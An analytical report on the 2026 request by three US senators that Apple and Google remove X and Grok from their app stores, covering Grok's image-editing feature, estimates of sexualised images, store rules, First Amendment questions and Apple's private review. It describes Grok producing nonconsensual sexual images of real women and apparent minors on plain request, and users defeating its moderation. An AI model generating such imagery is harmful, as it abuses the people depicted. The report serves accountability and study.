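# The senators' request that Apple and Google remove X and Grok over sexual deepfakes

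## What was Grok being used to do, and why did attention turn to the app stores?

On 9 January 2026, three Democratic US senators, Ron Wyden, Ed Markey and Ben Ray Luján, wrote to the chief executives of Apple and Google and asked them to remove X and Grok from their app stores. X is a social network, formerly Twitter. Grok is an AI chatbot that can also make and edit pictures. Since late December, many people had been using it to undress or sexualise women and children in photographs, often publicly on X. Neither company removed either app. Apple privately threatened to remove Grok, but the public learned of this only in April.

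A sexual deepfake is a synthetic or altered image or video that shows a real person nude or in a sexual way. If that person has not consented, it is also nonconsensual intimate imagery (NCII), a term that includes real photographs. Sexual imagery of minors is child sexual abuse material (CSAM), regardless of consent. A picture of an imaginary adult in a bikini is none of these things, which matters a good deal for the statistics.

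### One owner for the tool and the network

Elon Musk bought Twitter, now called X, in 2022, and his AI company, xAI, makes Grok. xAI acquired X's parent company effective 28 March 2025, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a filing for the rocket company's stock market listing. By January 2026, the company that built the image tool therefore also owned the platform where the images appeared, so X could not blame an outside supplier.

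SpaceX, which Musk also controls, took over xAI and its legal trouble effective 2 February 2026, more than three weeks after the senators wrote. In its draft prospectus, SpaceX warned investors that inquiries into sexualised images could lead to lawsuits and loss of access to some markets, according to The Star's *Exclusive-SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026).

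The company behind Grok was still called xAI in January. It became SpaceXAI in July, according to ProPakistani's *Elon Musk’s xAI Officially Rebrands as SpaceXAI* (2026). In October, Musk said it would become SpaceXSI because President Trump wanted people to talk about "Super Intelligence" instead, Chu (2026) reported in *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*. So when Oregon and Virginia sued over Grok's images in November 2026, the Oregon complaint named SpaceX, X Corp. and two companies called SpaceX Super Intelligence, according to Silverman (2026) in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*.

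### Two routes to the image tools

Grok has a public account on X. When a user tags @Grok in a post or reply and makes a request, the chatbot answers in the same thread, with a picture if the user asked for one. The standalone Grok app and Grok.com work more like other chatbots, in that sessions are private and the user decides whether to share anything from them.

*AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from the European research group AI Forensics, describes images and videos made privately on Grok.com that showed full nudity and sexual acts, and were much more explicit than what the @Grok account was posting on X. The group reviewed two thousand user conversations with Grok and found nudity or sexual activity in the overwhelming majority. Some appeared to show minors, and the group reported those to French regulators. The total amount of such material is hard to estimate because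 outsiders cannot see private sessions. X began restricting image requests on its own platform around 9 January, but the Grok app and website continued as before.

Most accounts of the episode start with X's new "Edit image" button, which Musk promoted in a video he posted on 25 December 2025. According to PetaPixel's *X Users Have the Power to Edit Any Image Without Permission* (2025), a user hovered over any picture on the site, clicked the button and typed the desired change into a box, and Grok returned an altered version. The picture could be a stranger's, and X did not ask or notify the person whose image it was. Musk's demonstration was harmless, showing two children being added to a photograph of a couple. Some of the first people to object to the feature were artists worried about their work.

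The button was new on X's website, but the mobile app had offered the same function in a menu since at least April 2025, according to Roboin's *How to prevent your images from being edited with Grok* (2025). According to Digital Camera World, an investigative report in May 2025 found that the @Grok account was undressing people in photographs on request and posting the results publicly, after which Grok began to refuse similar requests. So xAI had more than six months' warning of this abuse, and it had already shown that it could get the chatbot to refuse at least some of the requests.

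The timing suggests that a post by Elon Musk, more than the button, set off the flood of images. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a New York Times investigation, dates the surge of interest to 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. Grok's account posted 311,762 images in the nine days before that and more than 4.4 million in the nine days after. The button had been live for most of the quieter period. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) tied the wave of complaints to the button, which surely made editing easier. But Musk, who owns the site, had now shown everyone a use for the tool, and people copied him, mostly with other people's photographs.

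### Why it spread so fast on X

Nudify apps, which can be used to undress people in photos or place them in sexual images, existed long before Grok could do this. With an ordinary nudify app, the abuser has to find the app, save the victim's picture, upload it, and then find somewhere to publish the result. On X, the abuser only had to post a single reply.

For *Grok Unleashed*, the first large analysis of the images, Bouchaud (2026) collected 50,000 posts that mentioned @Grok between 25 December and 1 January. About 95% were replies, and in 97.5% of those the person calling on Grok had not written the post above. At least a quarter of all the mentions asked for an image. So the typical abusive case was a stranger making a request underneath somebody's own photograph. The altered version appeared in the same thread, where the person in the picture and her followers would see it and the next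 user could ask for something worse. Bouchaud also found teenagers who had asked Grok for innocent pictures of themselves, and below them other users asking for sexual or degrading ones, which Grok also produced.

AI Forensics, which published Bouchaud's work, stresses that plain requests were enough to produce these images and that users did not have to get around any safeguard. It also says in its brief that each finished image was one click away from more than 500 million users. Imran Ahmed, who runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that studies online abuse, told Conger and colleagues that earlier nudifying tools had "never had the distribution, ease of use or the integration" that Grok had on X.

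Only 6% of the images in Bouchaud's sample showed public figures, and he concluded that most of the rest probably showed regular users and minor influencers. The commentator Ashley St. Clair told Fortune (2026) that users were turning pictures from her X profile into explicit images, including some that she said depicted her as a minor. *Dark web users cite Grok as tool for making 'criminal imagery'* (2026), from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that works to stop child sexual abuse online, describes how researchers found topless images of girls on a dark web forum. The images are linked to Grok by the forum users' own claims to have made them with it.

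### How many images?

Most later reporting leans on two estimates, both published on 22 January.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok publicly posted 3,002,712 sexualised images on X over 11 days, from 29 December to 8 January (some reports give 9 January as the last day). Its researchers used an AI tool to classify a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images Grok posted in that period. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that an image counted as sexualised if it was photorealistic and showed a person in a sexual position or situation, or in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, or if it showed sexual fluids. The researchers found 12,995 such images, or 65% of the sample. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* lists 101 sexualised images of apparent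 minors in the sample, about 0.5%, which scales to 23,338 across all the images.

With 20,000 images, the random error in the headline figure of 65% is less than a percentage point. The figure for minors is less certain because it is based on 101 pictures. The usual 95% margin gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000. That range doesn't account for mistakes about age, which are easy to make with older teenagers.

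The estimate's main weakness is that the Center did not look at the original photographs or at what users had typed. The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* noted that the Center therefore could not tell how many images were edits of real photographs and how many Grok had generated from a description, whether a source picture was already sexualised, or whether the person in it had agreed. An image made for a woman who asked Grok to change the colour of her own swimsuit would count towards the 3 million, as would a wholly invented image of a person on a beach.

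Conger and her colleagues reached a lower estimate with a different method. Their total of 4.4 million images posted between 31 December and 8 January came from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X. They ran 525,000 images from 1 to 7 January through two AI models, one to identify images containing women and one to identify sexual images, and checked a selection by hand. They found that at least 41% of the images, or 1.8 million, most likely contained sexualised imagery of women. They gave no figure for minors.

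Part of the gap between 41% and 65% arises because the newspaper counted only women, while the Center counted everyone. The newspaper's count also has a weakness, because its article doesn't define "sexual". What qualified depended on how the second model classified each image, with only the hand checks to correct it. The newspaper's count can't distinguish altered photographs from images of invented people any better than the Center's can.

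Bouchaud's earlier sample provides a check on both, though he avoids generalising from it. He gathered 20,000 images that Grok had generated between 25 December and 1 January, mostly before the peak, and used a Google model to describe each one. About 53% showed people in "minimal attire", such as underwear or bikinis. Two percent showed someone who appeared to be 18 or younger, in any clothing. He checked that group by hand and found 30 images of young women or girls in minimal attire, or 0.15% of the sample. This is well below the Center's 0.5%, but the periods and methods differ too much to read much into the gap.

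None of the three counted victims. Bouchaud's 20,000 images came from about 8,500 requesters, and a single photograph could be the subject of several requests. Mr. Deepfakes, once among the largest forums for fake sexual videos of real people, hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 individuals at its peak in 2023, or about eleven per person. Grok's ratio could be higher or lower, so the figure of 3 million images is very little help in estimating the number of victims.

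The evidence supports an estimate of roughly two to three million images, sexualised on a broad definition, that Grok posted in under two weeks. An unknown share of them altered real people's photographs without permission, and that share was probably large, given how many of the requests were made under other people's posts. The 3 million figure is now wrongly repeated as a count of nonconsensual images. OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents with a machine-written summary, presents it that way. Dupré (2026), in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*, writes of "millions of nonconsensual sexualized images" and links to the New York Times estimate, which did not measure consent. All of these numbers leave out images people made in private on the app and the website.

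### What an app store can stop

By early January authorities in several countries had opened investigations, but these take months. Bloomberg's *Grok’s Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026) observed that the tool kept running in the United States with little government interference. Appealing to the owner seemed unlikely to work, because he had been advertising the feature. The remaining option was to appeal to Apple and Google. Their store rules already prohibited apps of this kind, and they had removed similar nudify apps from other developers, as Engadget pointed out. A coalition of 28 women's, child-safety and digital-rights groups petitioned them to drop Grok, and the senators made their own request in the January letter.

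Apple and Google exercise this power through app review, in which they check an app or update against their store rules before release or after a complaint. They can remove an app that fails, which stops new users from downloading it from the store and existing users from getting updates. They can also cut off the in-app payments they handle, which became more relevant once X had limited image requests on its platform to paying subscribers.

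However, removing an app from the stores does not disable copies that people have already installed. These keep working at least until they become too outdated for the phone's software or the app's online service. Android users can also install apps from outside Google's store. The websites stay up as well, and the "Edit image" button first appeared on X's website in December.

App reviewers also have trouble catching this sort of problem because the image model runs on xAI's servers. The company can loosen or tighten what Grok will draw without sending Apple or Google anything to check. The app could pass review one month and behave quite differently the next without an update.

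Removing each app would have had a different effect. Removing the Grok app would have closed off one way for new users to reach the private and more explicit tool, but the @Grok account, which posted the images in all three samples, would have kept answering requests inside X. Removing X would have targeted the public abuse, but would also have kept new users from downloading a social network that most people use for other things.

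## What did the senators ask for, and how strong was their case?

Senators Wyden, Markey and Luján told Tim Cook of Apple and Sundar Pichai of Google that they "must remove these apps", X and Grok, until X dealt with its policy violations, according to Reuters' *Democratic US senators demand Apple, Google take X and Grok off*. Failing that, the senators wanted the companies to take the apps down temporarily while they investigated. They asked for a written answer within two weeks, by 23 January.

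The fallback request is easier to defend because an investigation has an end, while it is harder to say when X would have "addressed" its violations. That could mean blocking edits of real people, blocking all sexual images, or switching off the image tool. The night before the letter, X limited image generation on its platform to paying subscribers. Smalley reported in *Lawmakers call on app stores to remove Grok, X over sexualized deepfakes* that Wyden said this only made users "pay for the privilege of producing horrific images".

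### The evidence in the letter

The senators described altered pictures of real women being sexually abused, humiliated, hurt and killed, and sexualised pictures of children. They gave two different counts of the images of children. The letter cites an archive from the Grok app with nearly 100 images of potential child sexual abuse material generated since August. The press release from Senator Ron Wyden's office, *Wyden, Markey and Lujan Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*, gives "more than 70 sexualized images of children" over the same period. Both counts could be true of one archive, but sexualised images are the broader category, so that count should be the higher one.

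Both figures probably come from the private Grok conversations that AI Forensics studied. Wired magazine published findings from that study on 7 January, two days before the letter, and August was when xAI introduced "Spicy Mode", which let Grok users generate adult content. The group's own brief does not count the images that seemed to show minors. If this is the right source, the most serious evidence in the letter concerns the Grok app and website. The evidence against X was the large number of altered photographs posted publicly.

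The senators called the images "likely illegal", but the headline of their press release overstated the case by dropping "likely". Experts told The Verge's *Grok is undressing children* that an AI image of an identifiable minor in a bikini may not break current US law on child sexual abuse material. They said images that appear to include semen could break both that law and the Take It Down Act, a 2025 federal law against publishing nonconsensual intimate imagery. British law is clearer on some of the material. According to the Internet Watch Foundation's *AI tool Grok used to create child sexual abuse imagery, watchdog says* (2026), the girls in the dark web images were aged 11 to 13, and analysts considered those images criminal in the UK.

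Apple and Google did not need to settle any of this, because their store rules prohibit plenty of legal content.

### What the store rules required

Apple and Google set these rules as terms for developers, and neither a senator nor a victim can enforce them. The versions in force in January were Google's *Developer Program Policy* (2025), effective from 30 October, and Apple's *App Review Guidelines* (2025), dated November. The table includes three rules the senators did not quote.

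| Rule | Did the senators quote it? | AI output or user posts? | Does it require removal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google: child endangerment | Yes | Both | Apps that fail to ban such content are "subject to immediate removal" |
| Google: sexual content, including deepfakes without consent | No | Both | Google does not "allow" it, but the rule sets no penalty |
| Apple 1.1: "offensive" or "just plain creepy" content | Yes | Both | No, apps "should not" include it |
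| Apple 1.1.2: realistic portrayals of people being killed, tortured or abused | No | Both | No, as for 1.1 |
| Apple 1.1.4: overtly sexual or pornographic material | Yes | Both | No, as for 1.1 |
| Apple 1.2: user-generated content | No | Mainly user posts | Apps used "primarily" for porn or objectifying real people "may be removed without notice" |

The senators made Google's rule on child endangerment, which looks like the firmest of these, seem firmer than it is by joining two separate passages. In the first, Google threatens immediate removal of apps that do not prohibit users from "creating, uploading, or distributing" content that helps people exploit or abuse children. In the second, it bans using apps to endanger children and lists the sexualisation of minors as an example. Only the first passage mentions immediate removal, and X could answer that it did prohibit such content. Musk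 had said on 3 January that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as people who uploaded it. Google could therefore cite the wording to justify not removing the apps immediately, although a ban like that does little when the company's own tool carries out the forbidden request.

Google's separate child-safety standards for social apps such as X also required developers to certify that they took appropriate action on child sexual abuse material once they had "actual knowledge" of it. By January, X would have struggled to claim it didn't know about such material, because Grok's account had posted an apology for a sexualised image of two young girls.

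The senators quoted no Google policy covering adult women, who made up most of the victims. This omission was strange because Google's rule on sexual content fits the case almost exactly. Its examples of violations include apps that "claim to undress people", even as a prank, and non-consensual sexual content made with deepfake technology. The second example clearly applies, though the first is arguable because neither Grok nor X advertised itself as an undressing app.

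Apple's rules are vaguer. "Just plain creepy" can cover almost anything, and Apple tells developers in its introduction that it will know an app is over the line when it sees it. This makes it easy to show that Grok broke the rule but very hard to show that Apple had to act. The ban on overtly sexual material is more precise, since Apple defines such material as explicit displays of sexual organs or activities, intended to arouse. Most of the pictures that @Grok posted on X showed people in bikinis or underwear, and many of those would not meet this definition, but the nudity and sex acts that people were making privately in Grok would. Apple's rule 1.1.2 directly names the kind of content in the senators' worst examples, the pictures of women being hurt or killed.

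The omitted rule on user-generated content sets the only firm requirement in this part of Apple's guidelines. Social apps must include a method for filtering objectionable material, a way to report it with timely responses, and a way to block abusive users. X's filtering was failing publicly on an enormous scale. It is unclear whether pictures from the @Grok account count as user content, since a user types the request but the company's account posts the result. Apple could avoid this question by relying on the broader rule 1.1, which covers anything in an app.

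The senators had a good case that both apps were breaking the rules, but a much weaker case that the rules obliged Apple or Google to remove them. Their case was stronger against the Grok app than against X.

### Were the stores really safer?

The senators also appealed to the companies' self-interest. They wrote that ignoring Grok "would undermine your claims in public and in court" that app stores are safer than direct downloads. Both companies rely on that claim to defend their control over apps and payments. Apple says in its guidelines that its review process has made its platforms the safest in the world for consumers. In *Epic Games v. Apple* (2023), a federal appeals court accepted security and privacy as legitimate reasons for Apple to keep rival stores off the iPhone.

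John Gruber (2026), who writes the Apple blog Daring Fireball, called this "a good pressure point". He argued that the companies either enforce their rules as plainly written or enforce them according to whim and the political climate.

The argument is logically weaker than it sounds. A store can miss one terrible app and still be safer than no store, since app review also looks for malware and fraud. But Grok is a bad case for the companies. Someone who installed it from the App Store got the same image model as someone who opened the website, so app review had added no protection against this harm. The argument had force because this failure was embarrassing, although Apple did not give up its claim that the store makes users safer. When senators reintroduced a competition bill in June, Apple again said the bill threatened privacy and security, according to iClarified's *Apple Slams Revived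 US Antitrust Bill as 'European-Style Regulation'* (2026).

### ICEBlock and Red Dot

The senators also pointed to the stores' quick removal in October 2025 of ICEBlock and Red Dot, which let people report and track sightings of US immigration agents. They wrote that these apps "were not creating or hosting harmful or illegal content", as CyberScoop's *Dems pressure Google, Apple to drop X app* reported, and that the companies had removed them solely because the administration said they endangered agents.

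Some of the senators' details need correcting. ICEBlock was only ever an iPhone app, so Google could not have removed it, though Google did remove Red Dot. In their press release, the senators blame pressure from the Department of Homeland Security, but the best-known demand to remove ICEBlock came from the Justice Department. Pam Bondi, then attorney general, said publicly that her department had demanded the app's removal and that Apple had complied the same day.

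Apple maintains that ICEBlock was dangerous. In September 2026, it told a lawmaker that the app put both agents and detainees at risk, according to AppleInsider's *Safety concerns forced ICEblock removal, Apple tells lawmaker* (2026). Physical danger to identifiable people is a reasonable ground for removing an app. But the rule Apple cited to ICEBlock's developer was 1.1.1, which covers mean-spirited content, especially in apps that could "humiliate, intimidate or harm" a particular person or group. That description also fits a stranger using Grok to post a fake undressed image of a woman beneath her own photograph. Because these images were public, Apple could see the humiliation for itself without relying on an official's account.

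The comparison alone doesn't justify removing X. The senators evidently thought the ICEBlock decision was wrong, and a company that agreed with them could be consistent by restoring ICEBlock and leaving X alone. ICEBlock was also a small app with one purpose, so removing it affected little else. The comparison does show that Apple could act within a day when it wanted to, and that it had not always waited for proof of illegality.

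### Why single out Grok?

Other AI tools can make sexual deepfakes too. A week after the January letter, eight Democratic senators, including Luján, described a case in another letter, which Senator Adam Schiff's office published in *Sen. Schiff Joins Sen. Blunt Rochester, Colleagues* (2026). In a Reddit community devoted to getting around AI safety measures, a user asked for a picture of a woman in a sari to be changed so that she wore a bikini, and another user promptly produced it.

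That detail largely answers the objection, because a plain request was enough on Grok. *Grok’d*, by the Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), a British research group, compares Grok with ChatGPT, which filters unsafe prompts, and with Google's image tool Nano Banana, which prohibits explicit content and embeds watermarks. It says both were "far less visibly abused at scale". The word "visibly" matters because abuse in a private chat leaves little for researchers to find.

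Over 24 hours, the deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudifying images an hour from the @Grok account, against an average of 79 an hour for five other leading deepfake sites combined. UltraViolet's *Coalition of 28 Digital Rights, Child Safety, and Women's Rights Organizations* (2026), an open letter to Apple, gives Oh's figure for Grok alongside one from the content analysis firm Copyleaks, of roughly one nonconsensual sexualised image a minute. The two differ by a factor of more than 100, but they don't measure the same thing. Copyleaks was trying to count only nonconsensual images, and Oh's category was much broader. Even so, only a very large error in Oh's counts could explain the gap between Grok and the other sites.

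### Lawful speech on X

Removing X would also have hurt its lawful users, including politicians, journalists and emergency services who rely on it to reach the public. The senators could reply that they had asked for a suspension, and that existing users would keep their apps and anyone could still use the website.

Apple had pulled the blogging network Tumblr over similar content in 2018, as Gruber recalled in Daring Fireball's *Why Are Grok and X Still Available in App Stores?* (2026), published the day before the letter. Apple let Tumblr back the next month, after Tumblr announced a ban on adult content. Gruber thought the stores would surely remove a new social network with the content then on X, but that X was "seemingly untouchable for political reasons".

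Still, the objection is a serious argument against removing X but a weak one against removing Grok. The senators combined their best-supported demand, removing Grok, with the one that was easiest to refuse, removing X. It would have been better to ask Apple and Google to remove the Grok app immediately and give X a short deadline to stop @Grok from editing pictures of real people.

### Persuasion or coercion?

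The senators were also open to a charge of hypocrisy, because their letter complained about jawboning in the case of ICEBlock while trying to get Apple and Google to drop X. Jawboning is when officials pressure a private company to restrict speech or services without using a formal legal power.

American officials may criticise speech and urge companies to act, but the First Amendment bars them from threatening to use government power to punish or suppress speech. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the gun-rights group alleged that Maria Vullo, then New York's financial regulator, had pressed insurers to cut ties with it. According to the complaint, she told the insurance market Lloyd's that she would be less interested in unrelated violations if it did so. The Supreme Court held unanimously that the group had a valid First Amendment claim. To distinguish persuasion from coercion,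 judges consider the official's wording and authority, how the company understood the message, and whether the official mentioned adverse consequences.

The facts of an earlier decision, *Kennedy v. Warren* (2023), are closer to those of the senators' request. Senator Elizabeth Warren had written to Amazon urging it to change how it promoted books with COVID-19 misinformation, and her letter named one of them. A federal appeals court treated the letter as persuasion, partly because a single senator had no power to punish Amazon on her own.

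Wyden, Markey and Luján had little formal power over Apple and Google. Their party was in the minority, so they chaired no committees and could not issue a subpoena or schedule a committee hearing by themselves. They could ask questions, publish the answers and vote on bills. A court would very probably call their request persuasion, although a cautious lawyer would have advised softer wording than "must remove" and a suspicious reader could take the mention of competition bills as a threat. The senators did not offer to drop those bills in return for removal, and they would have needed a majority of Congress to pass them.

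The demand over ICEBlock came much closer to coercion. Bondi ran the Justice Department, which prosecutes federal crimes and had antitrust cases under way against both Apple and Google. A company in that position has good reason to take a request as a threat, however it is worded.

The two cases are legally quite different, but the political worry remains. Three Democrats asked two companies to restrict a network whose owner had spent heavily to elect a Republican president. If the stores grant such requests, the next one may come from officials with more power and a worse reason. The best safeguard is for the stores to apply a published rule to the evidence and give the same answer whoever complains.

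### Who else asked

The 28 advocacy groups wrote to both companies on 14 January. UltraViolet, a women's rights organisation, led the campaign, and the signatories included the National Organization for Women, Fairplay, the Consumer Federation of America and Free Press. They also included #TeslaTakedown, a protest movement against Musk, which probably made the coalition look less neutral.

The groups did better than the senators on the rules, however. They cited Apple's rule on user content and its ban on services used primarily for the "objectification of real people", though the word "primarily" makes that ban hard to apply to X. In the companion letter to Google, UltraViolet and its partners cited five policies, including the ones on AI-generated content and on moderating what users post. They also accused both companies of profiting from the abuse. In UltraViolet's press release, *Open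 Letter Signed by Coalition of 28 Organizations* (2026), a staff attorney at Fairplay said the stores should remove Grok if it "can't be made safe".

Other officials mostly had different targets. The eight Democratic senators wrote to Alphabet, Meta, X, TikTok, Snap and Reddit, asking for policies and documents by 29 January. They did not write to Apple or ask anyone to remove an app.

No Republican signed the January letter. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who had sponsored the Take It Down Act, said many of the images were unacceptable and violated that law, but he was encouraged that X was taking the problem seriously. Republican state officials were harder on the company. Dave Sunday, Pennsylvania's Republican attorney general, helped lead a bipartisan group of 35 attorneys general who demanded further action from xAI, according to his office's *Attorney General Sunday Co-Leads Letter to xAI*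 (2026). Gentner Drummond of Oklahoma, another Republican, announced that he had joined them in his office's *Drummond demands xAI take action to protect children* (2026). The group acknowledged that other AI platforms had similar problems but wrote that Grok "merits special attention", according to Singer, Chun and colleagues (2026), in *35 State AGs Don’t Grok xAI, Issue Letter of Concern*. Unlike the three senators, the attorneys general had their own enforcement powers and addressed their demands directly to xAI.

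## How did X, xAI, Apple and Google respond?

For the first week of the surge, Musk treated the images largely as a joke. He reacted to news of them with a laugh-crying emoji, Smalley reported. On 3 January he warned about people using Grok to make illegal content, placing the responsibility on users and promising no change to the tool. When Fortune asked about the first restrictions, an X representative said they were "looking into" them and xAI sent an automated message reading "Legacy Media Lies", according to Nolan (2026), in *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation*.

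### The paywall of 8 January

Late on Thursday 8 January, the night before the senators wrote, the @Grok account began telling people on X that image generation and editing were "currently limited to paying subscribers".

The change stopped free users only when they tagged Grok in public replies, as TechSpot explained. They could still edit pictures on X's desktop site or by long-pressing an image in the X app. The Grok tab inside X also remained open, according to MacRumors' *U.S. Senators Ask Apple and Google to Remove X and Grok Apps* (2026). The standalone Grok app still made pictures without a subscription, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026).

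Wyden replied that X now made some users pay to produce the images "while Musk profits from the abuse of children". The British prime minister's spokesperson similarly called the result a "premium service" for unlawful images.

The paywall probably cut the number of public requests, since most people on X don't pay, and payment details might help the police trace an abuser. Henry Ajder, a British deepfakes expert, doubted that the details would help because people can give false ones or use temporary payment methods. He also said that identifying offenders afterwards does nothing to limit the model. Ashley St. Clair, the commentator whose pictures users had altered, said many of the accounts targeting her were already verified subscribers, so the paywall would not have stopped them.

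### The limits of 14 January

X's safety team announced two more restrictions on Wednesday 14 January. *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) quotes the statement, whose wording leaves large gaps.

| Step | Public requests to @Grok | Image tools elsewhere in X | Grok app and Grok.com |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 January: paywall | Paying subscribers only | Still free | Unchanged |
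| 14 January: limit on editing photos of real people | No edits into "revealing clothing such as bikinis", for any user | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| 14 January: geoblocking of images of real people in bikinis, underwear and similar | Blocked where such images are illegal | "Grok in X" blocked where such images are illegal | Not mentioned |

The limit on editing applied in every country, but X promised it only for "the Grok account", which posts the public replies. X's geoblocking, which switches a feature off for users in particular countries or regions, also covered the Grok tab inside X, but only where the law already prohibited the images. One such place was the UK, where X said it was complying with a law against creating nonconsensual deepfakes. Read literally, X's promises still allowed someone in a country without such a law to make the images in the Grok tab.

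Neither restriction mentioned the Grok app or Grok.com, where AI Forensics had found the most explicit material. Bloomberg's headline, *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026), was therefore too broad, although the article said the changes applied to users on X.

Hours before the announcement, Musk wrote that he was not aware of any "naked underage images" generated by Grok, adding "Literally zero." The word "naked" makes this a narrow denial, since most of the public images that worried researchers showed minors in underwear or swimwear. But by then, AI Forensics' evidence of apparent minors in private Grok conversations had been public for a week. Musk also dared users to break Grok's image moderation, and several quickly did. He blamed the lapses on "adversarial hacking" and said any problems would be fixed immediately, according to Huo in *Elon Musk's X to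 block AI chatbot Grok from making explicit images*.

### What Apple did in private

Apple made no public comment at the time. It replied to the senators on 30 January, a week after their deadline, but the public learned the letter's contents only in April, when NBC News obtained it.

Apple contacted the teams behind X and Grok after it received complaints and saw news coverage, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple reportedly threatened to remove Grok from the App Store*. Apple found that both apps violated its guidelines and told the developers to produce a plan to improve content moderation. The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store* cites the rule against "offensive, insensitive, upsetting" content, part of the broad rule 1.1 that the senators had quoted.

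The developer then submitted an update to the Grok app, which Apple rejected because the changes "didn't go far enough". Apple reviewed new versions of both apps and decided that X had "substantially resolved its violations" but that Grok was still out of compliance. It rejected Grok again and warned that without more changes "the app could be removed from the App Store". Apple approved Grok after further discussion and changes.

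Grok was therefore rejected at least twice before it passed. The Next Web says in its introduction that a second submission passed, but this leaves out one of the rejections.

The only firm date in Apple's account is that of its letter, 30 January. Apple reported the final approval in that letter, so all the steps must have happened by then. The public record doesn't show when Apple first made contact, when it rejected the updates or threatened removal, whether it set a deadline, or what xAI changed to get Grok approved. Grok could have been in breach for a few days after Apple's first message or for most of January.

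When Apple rejects an update, the version already in the store stays available, so new users could still download Grok while Apple and xAI negotiated. A rejection mainly keeps the developer from releasing new features and bug fixes, so the threat of removal put much more pressure on xAI.

Apple wrote that X had substantially resolved its violations, but said only that Grok had "substantially improved". An app can improve a great deal and still break the rules. Apple evidently considered the improvement sufficient, though in April NBC News was still finding sexualised images of real people generated by Grok.

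### Did the senators make Apple act?

Apple says it first contacted the developers because of complaints and news coverage. This is plausible, since the story had been in the news for a week when the senators wrote, and Apple had said years earlier that press reports and social media posts could prompt it to review an app.

However, Apple would have good reason not to mention the senators even if they had influenced it, because admitting that it acted on a politician's letter would invite more letters. AppleInsider made a similar point about the removal of ICEBlock, saying Apple was never going to admit to bowing to government pressure. The word "complaints" could also cover the January letter.

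The date of Apple's first message to xAI would largely settle whether the senators prompted Apple to act, but I can only guess at the timing from the record. If Apple wrote before 9 January, the senators can't have started the process, though they may have made Apple stricter later. If it wrote after that date, their letter was one of several possible causes, along with the demand UltraViolet and its partners made on 14 January and the actions governments were taking in the same days.

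The senators did get Apple to explain itself. Without their letter, the rejections and the threat might well have stayed private.

### Did Apple make xAI act?

Several reporters went further than Apple did in crediting it with the January changes to Grok. According to MacRumors' *Apple Threatened to Pull Grok From App Store Over Sexualized Images*, Apple "was in fact the instigator of the changes". The Next Web wrote that the disclosure explains the paywall, the limits on editing real people and the geoblocking. 9to5Mac said more cautiously that the details "help explain" them.

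In the text NBC News quoted, Apple says only that it demanded changes to two apps, rejected some versions and approved others. It does not claim credit for any of the restrictions X announced.

Geoblocking is the hardest of these to attribute to Apple. X limited it to places where the images were illegal, while Apple's rule on offensive content applies whether or not an image is legal. Government pressure is a much more likely cause. The European Commission ordered X to preserve its documents about Grok on 8 January, the same day as the paywall. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, and Malaysia followed the next day. Ofcom, the British media regulator, opened an investigation on 12 January, and California's attorney general announced one on 14 January, shortly before X published its new limits.

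Apple objected most strongly to the Grok app, but the paywall did not apply to that app and the statement of 14 January did not mention it. This also suggests that xAI was not acting mainly to satisfy Apple.

The results of Apple's second round of checks suggest that it may have had a part in the restrictions of 14 January, which applied to X but not to the Grok app. X passed and Grok failed, roughly as one would expect if Apple was judging those restrictions. Apple may have asked for them or simply noticed them, and without dates, nobody outside the companies can tell which.

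Apple's pressure is a more likely cause of the later, unannounced changes to the Grok app. Apple told xAI that the app needed more work or could be removed from the store, xAI changed the app, and Apple approved it. Regulators were pressing xAI too, but this is the only case where the reply describes a specific demand followed by a specific concession. X has neither confirmed nor denied this. Its statement after the NBC News report listed safeguards such as prompt filters and monitoring of public use, but did not mention Apple.

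### The Parler precedent

Apple has previously removed a social network over content moderation: Parler, which was popular with American conservatives. Apple (2021) explained the removal in a letter to two Republican lawmakers, Senator Mike Lee and Representative Ken Buck, who had asked why Parler had disappeared from the App Store.

Apple wrote that in most cases it tells a developer what is wrong and asks for a revised version, or gives the developer time to comply. Apple was then reviewing more than 100,000 submissions a week and rejecting about 40%, mostly for bugs and crashes. Developers of about 80% of the rejected apps made the changes and got them approved. In 2020, Apple rejected roughly 30,000 apps under its rules on abusive content and user posts, and eventually approved most of them.

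A developer can appeal to the App Review Board, whose investigators look at the app's history and can reverse a rejection. An Executive Review Board of experts and senior employees may take cases that are especially complex or could set a precedent.

On 8 January 2021, two days after the attack on the US Capitol, Apple told Parler to remove posts calling for violence and to explain how it would improve its moderation. Apple gave it 24 hours to respond, much less time than most apps get, because it had warned Parler several times before, the violations were egregious, and further harm was likely. Parler did not offer a sufficient plan. The review team and both boards then decided to remove the app. On 14 April, after long discussions, Apple told Parler that it would approve an updated version.

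Apple first handled Grok much as it had handled Parler, acting on outside reports, notifying the developer and asking for a moderation plan. Apple gave Parler a day to respond and removed it from the store when its answer fell short. The first two answers from Grok's developer also fell short, but Grok stayed in the store throughout. There is no public sign that either review board considered Grok, although a chatbot that made undressed images of strangers on request was surely a novel case.

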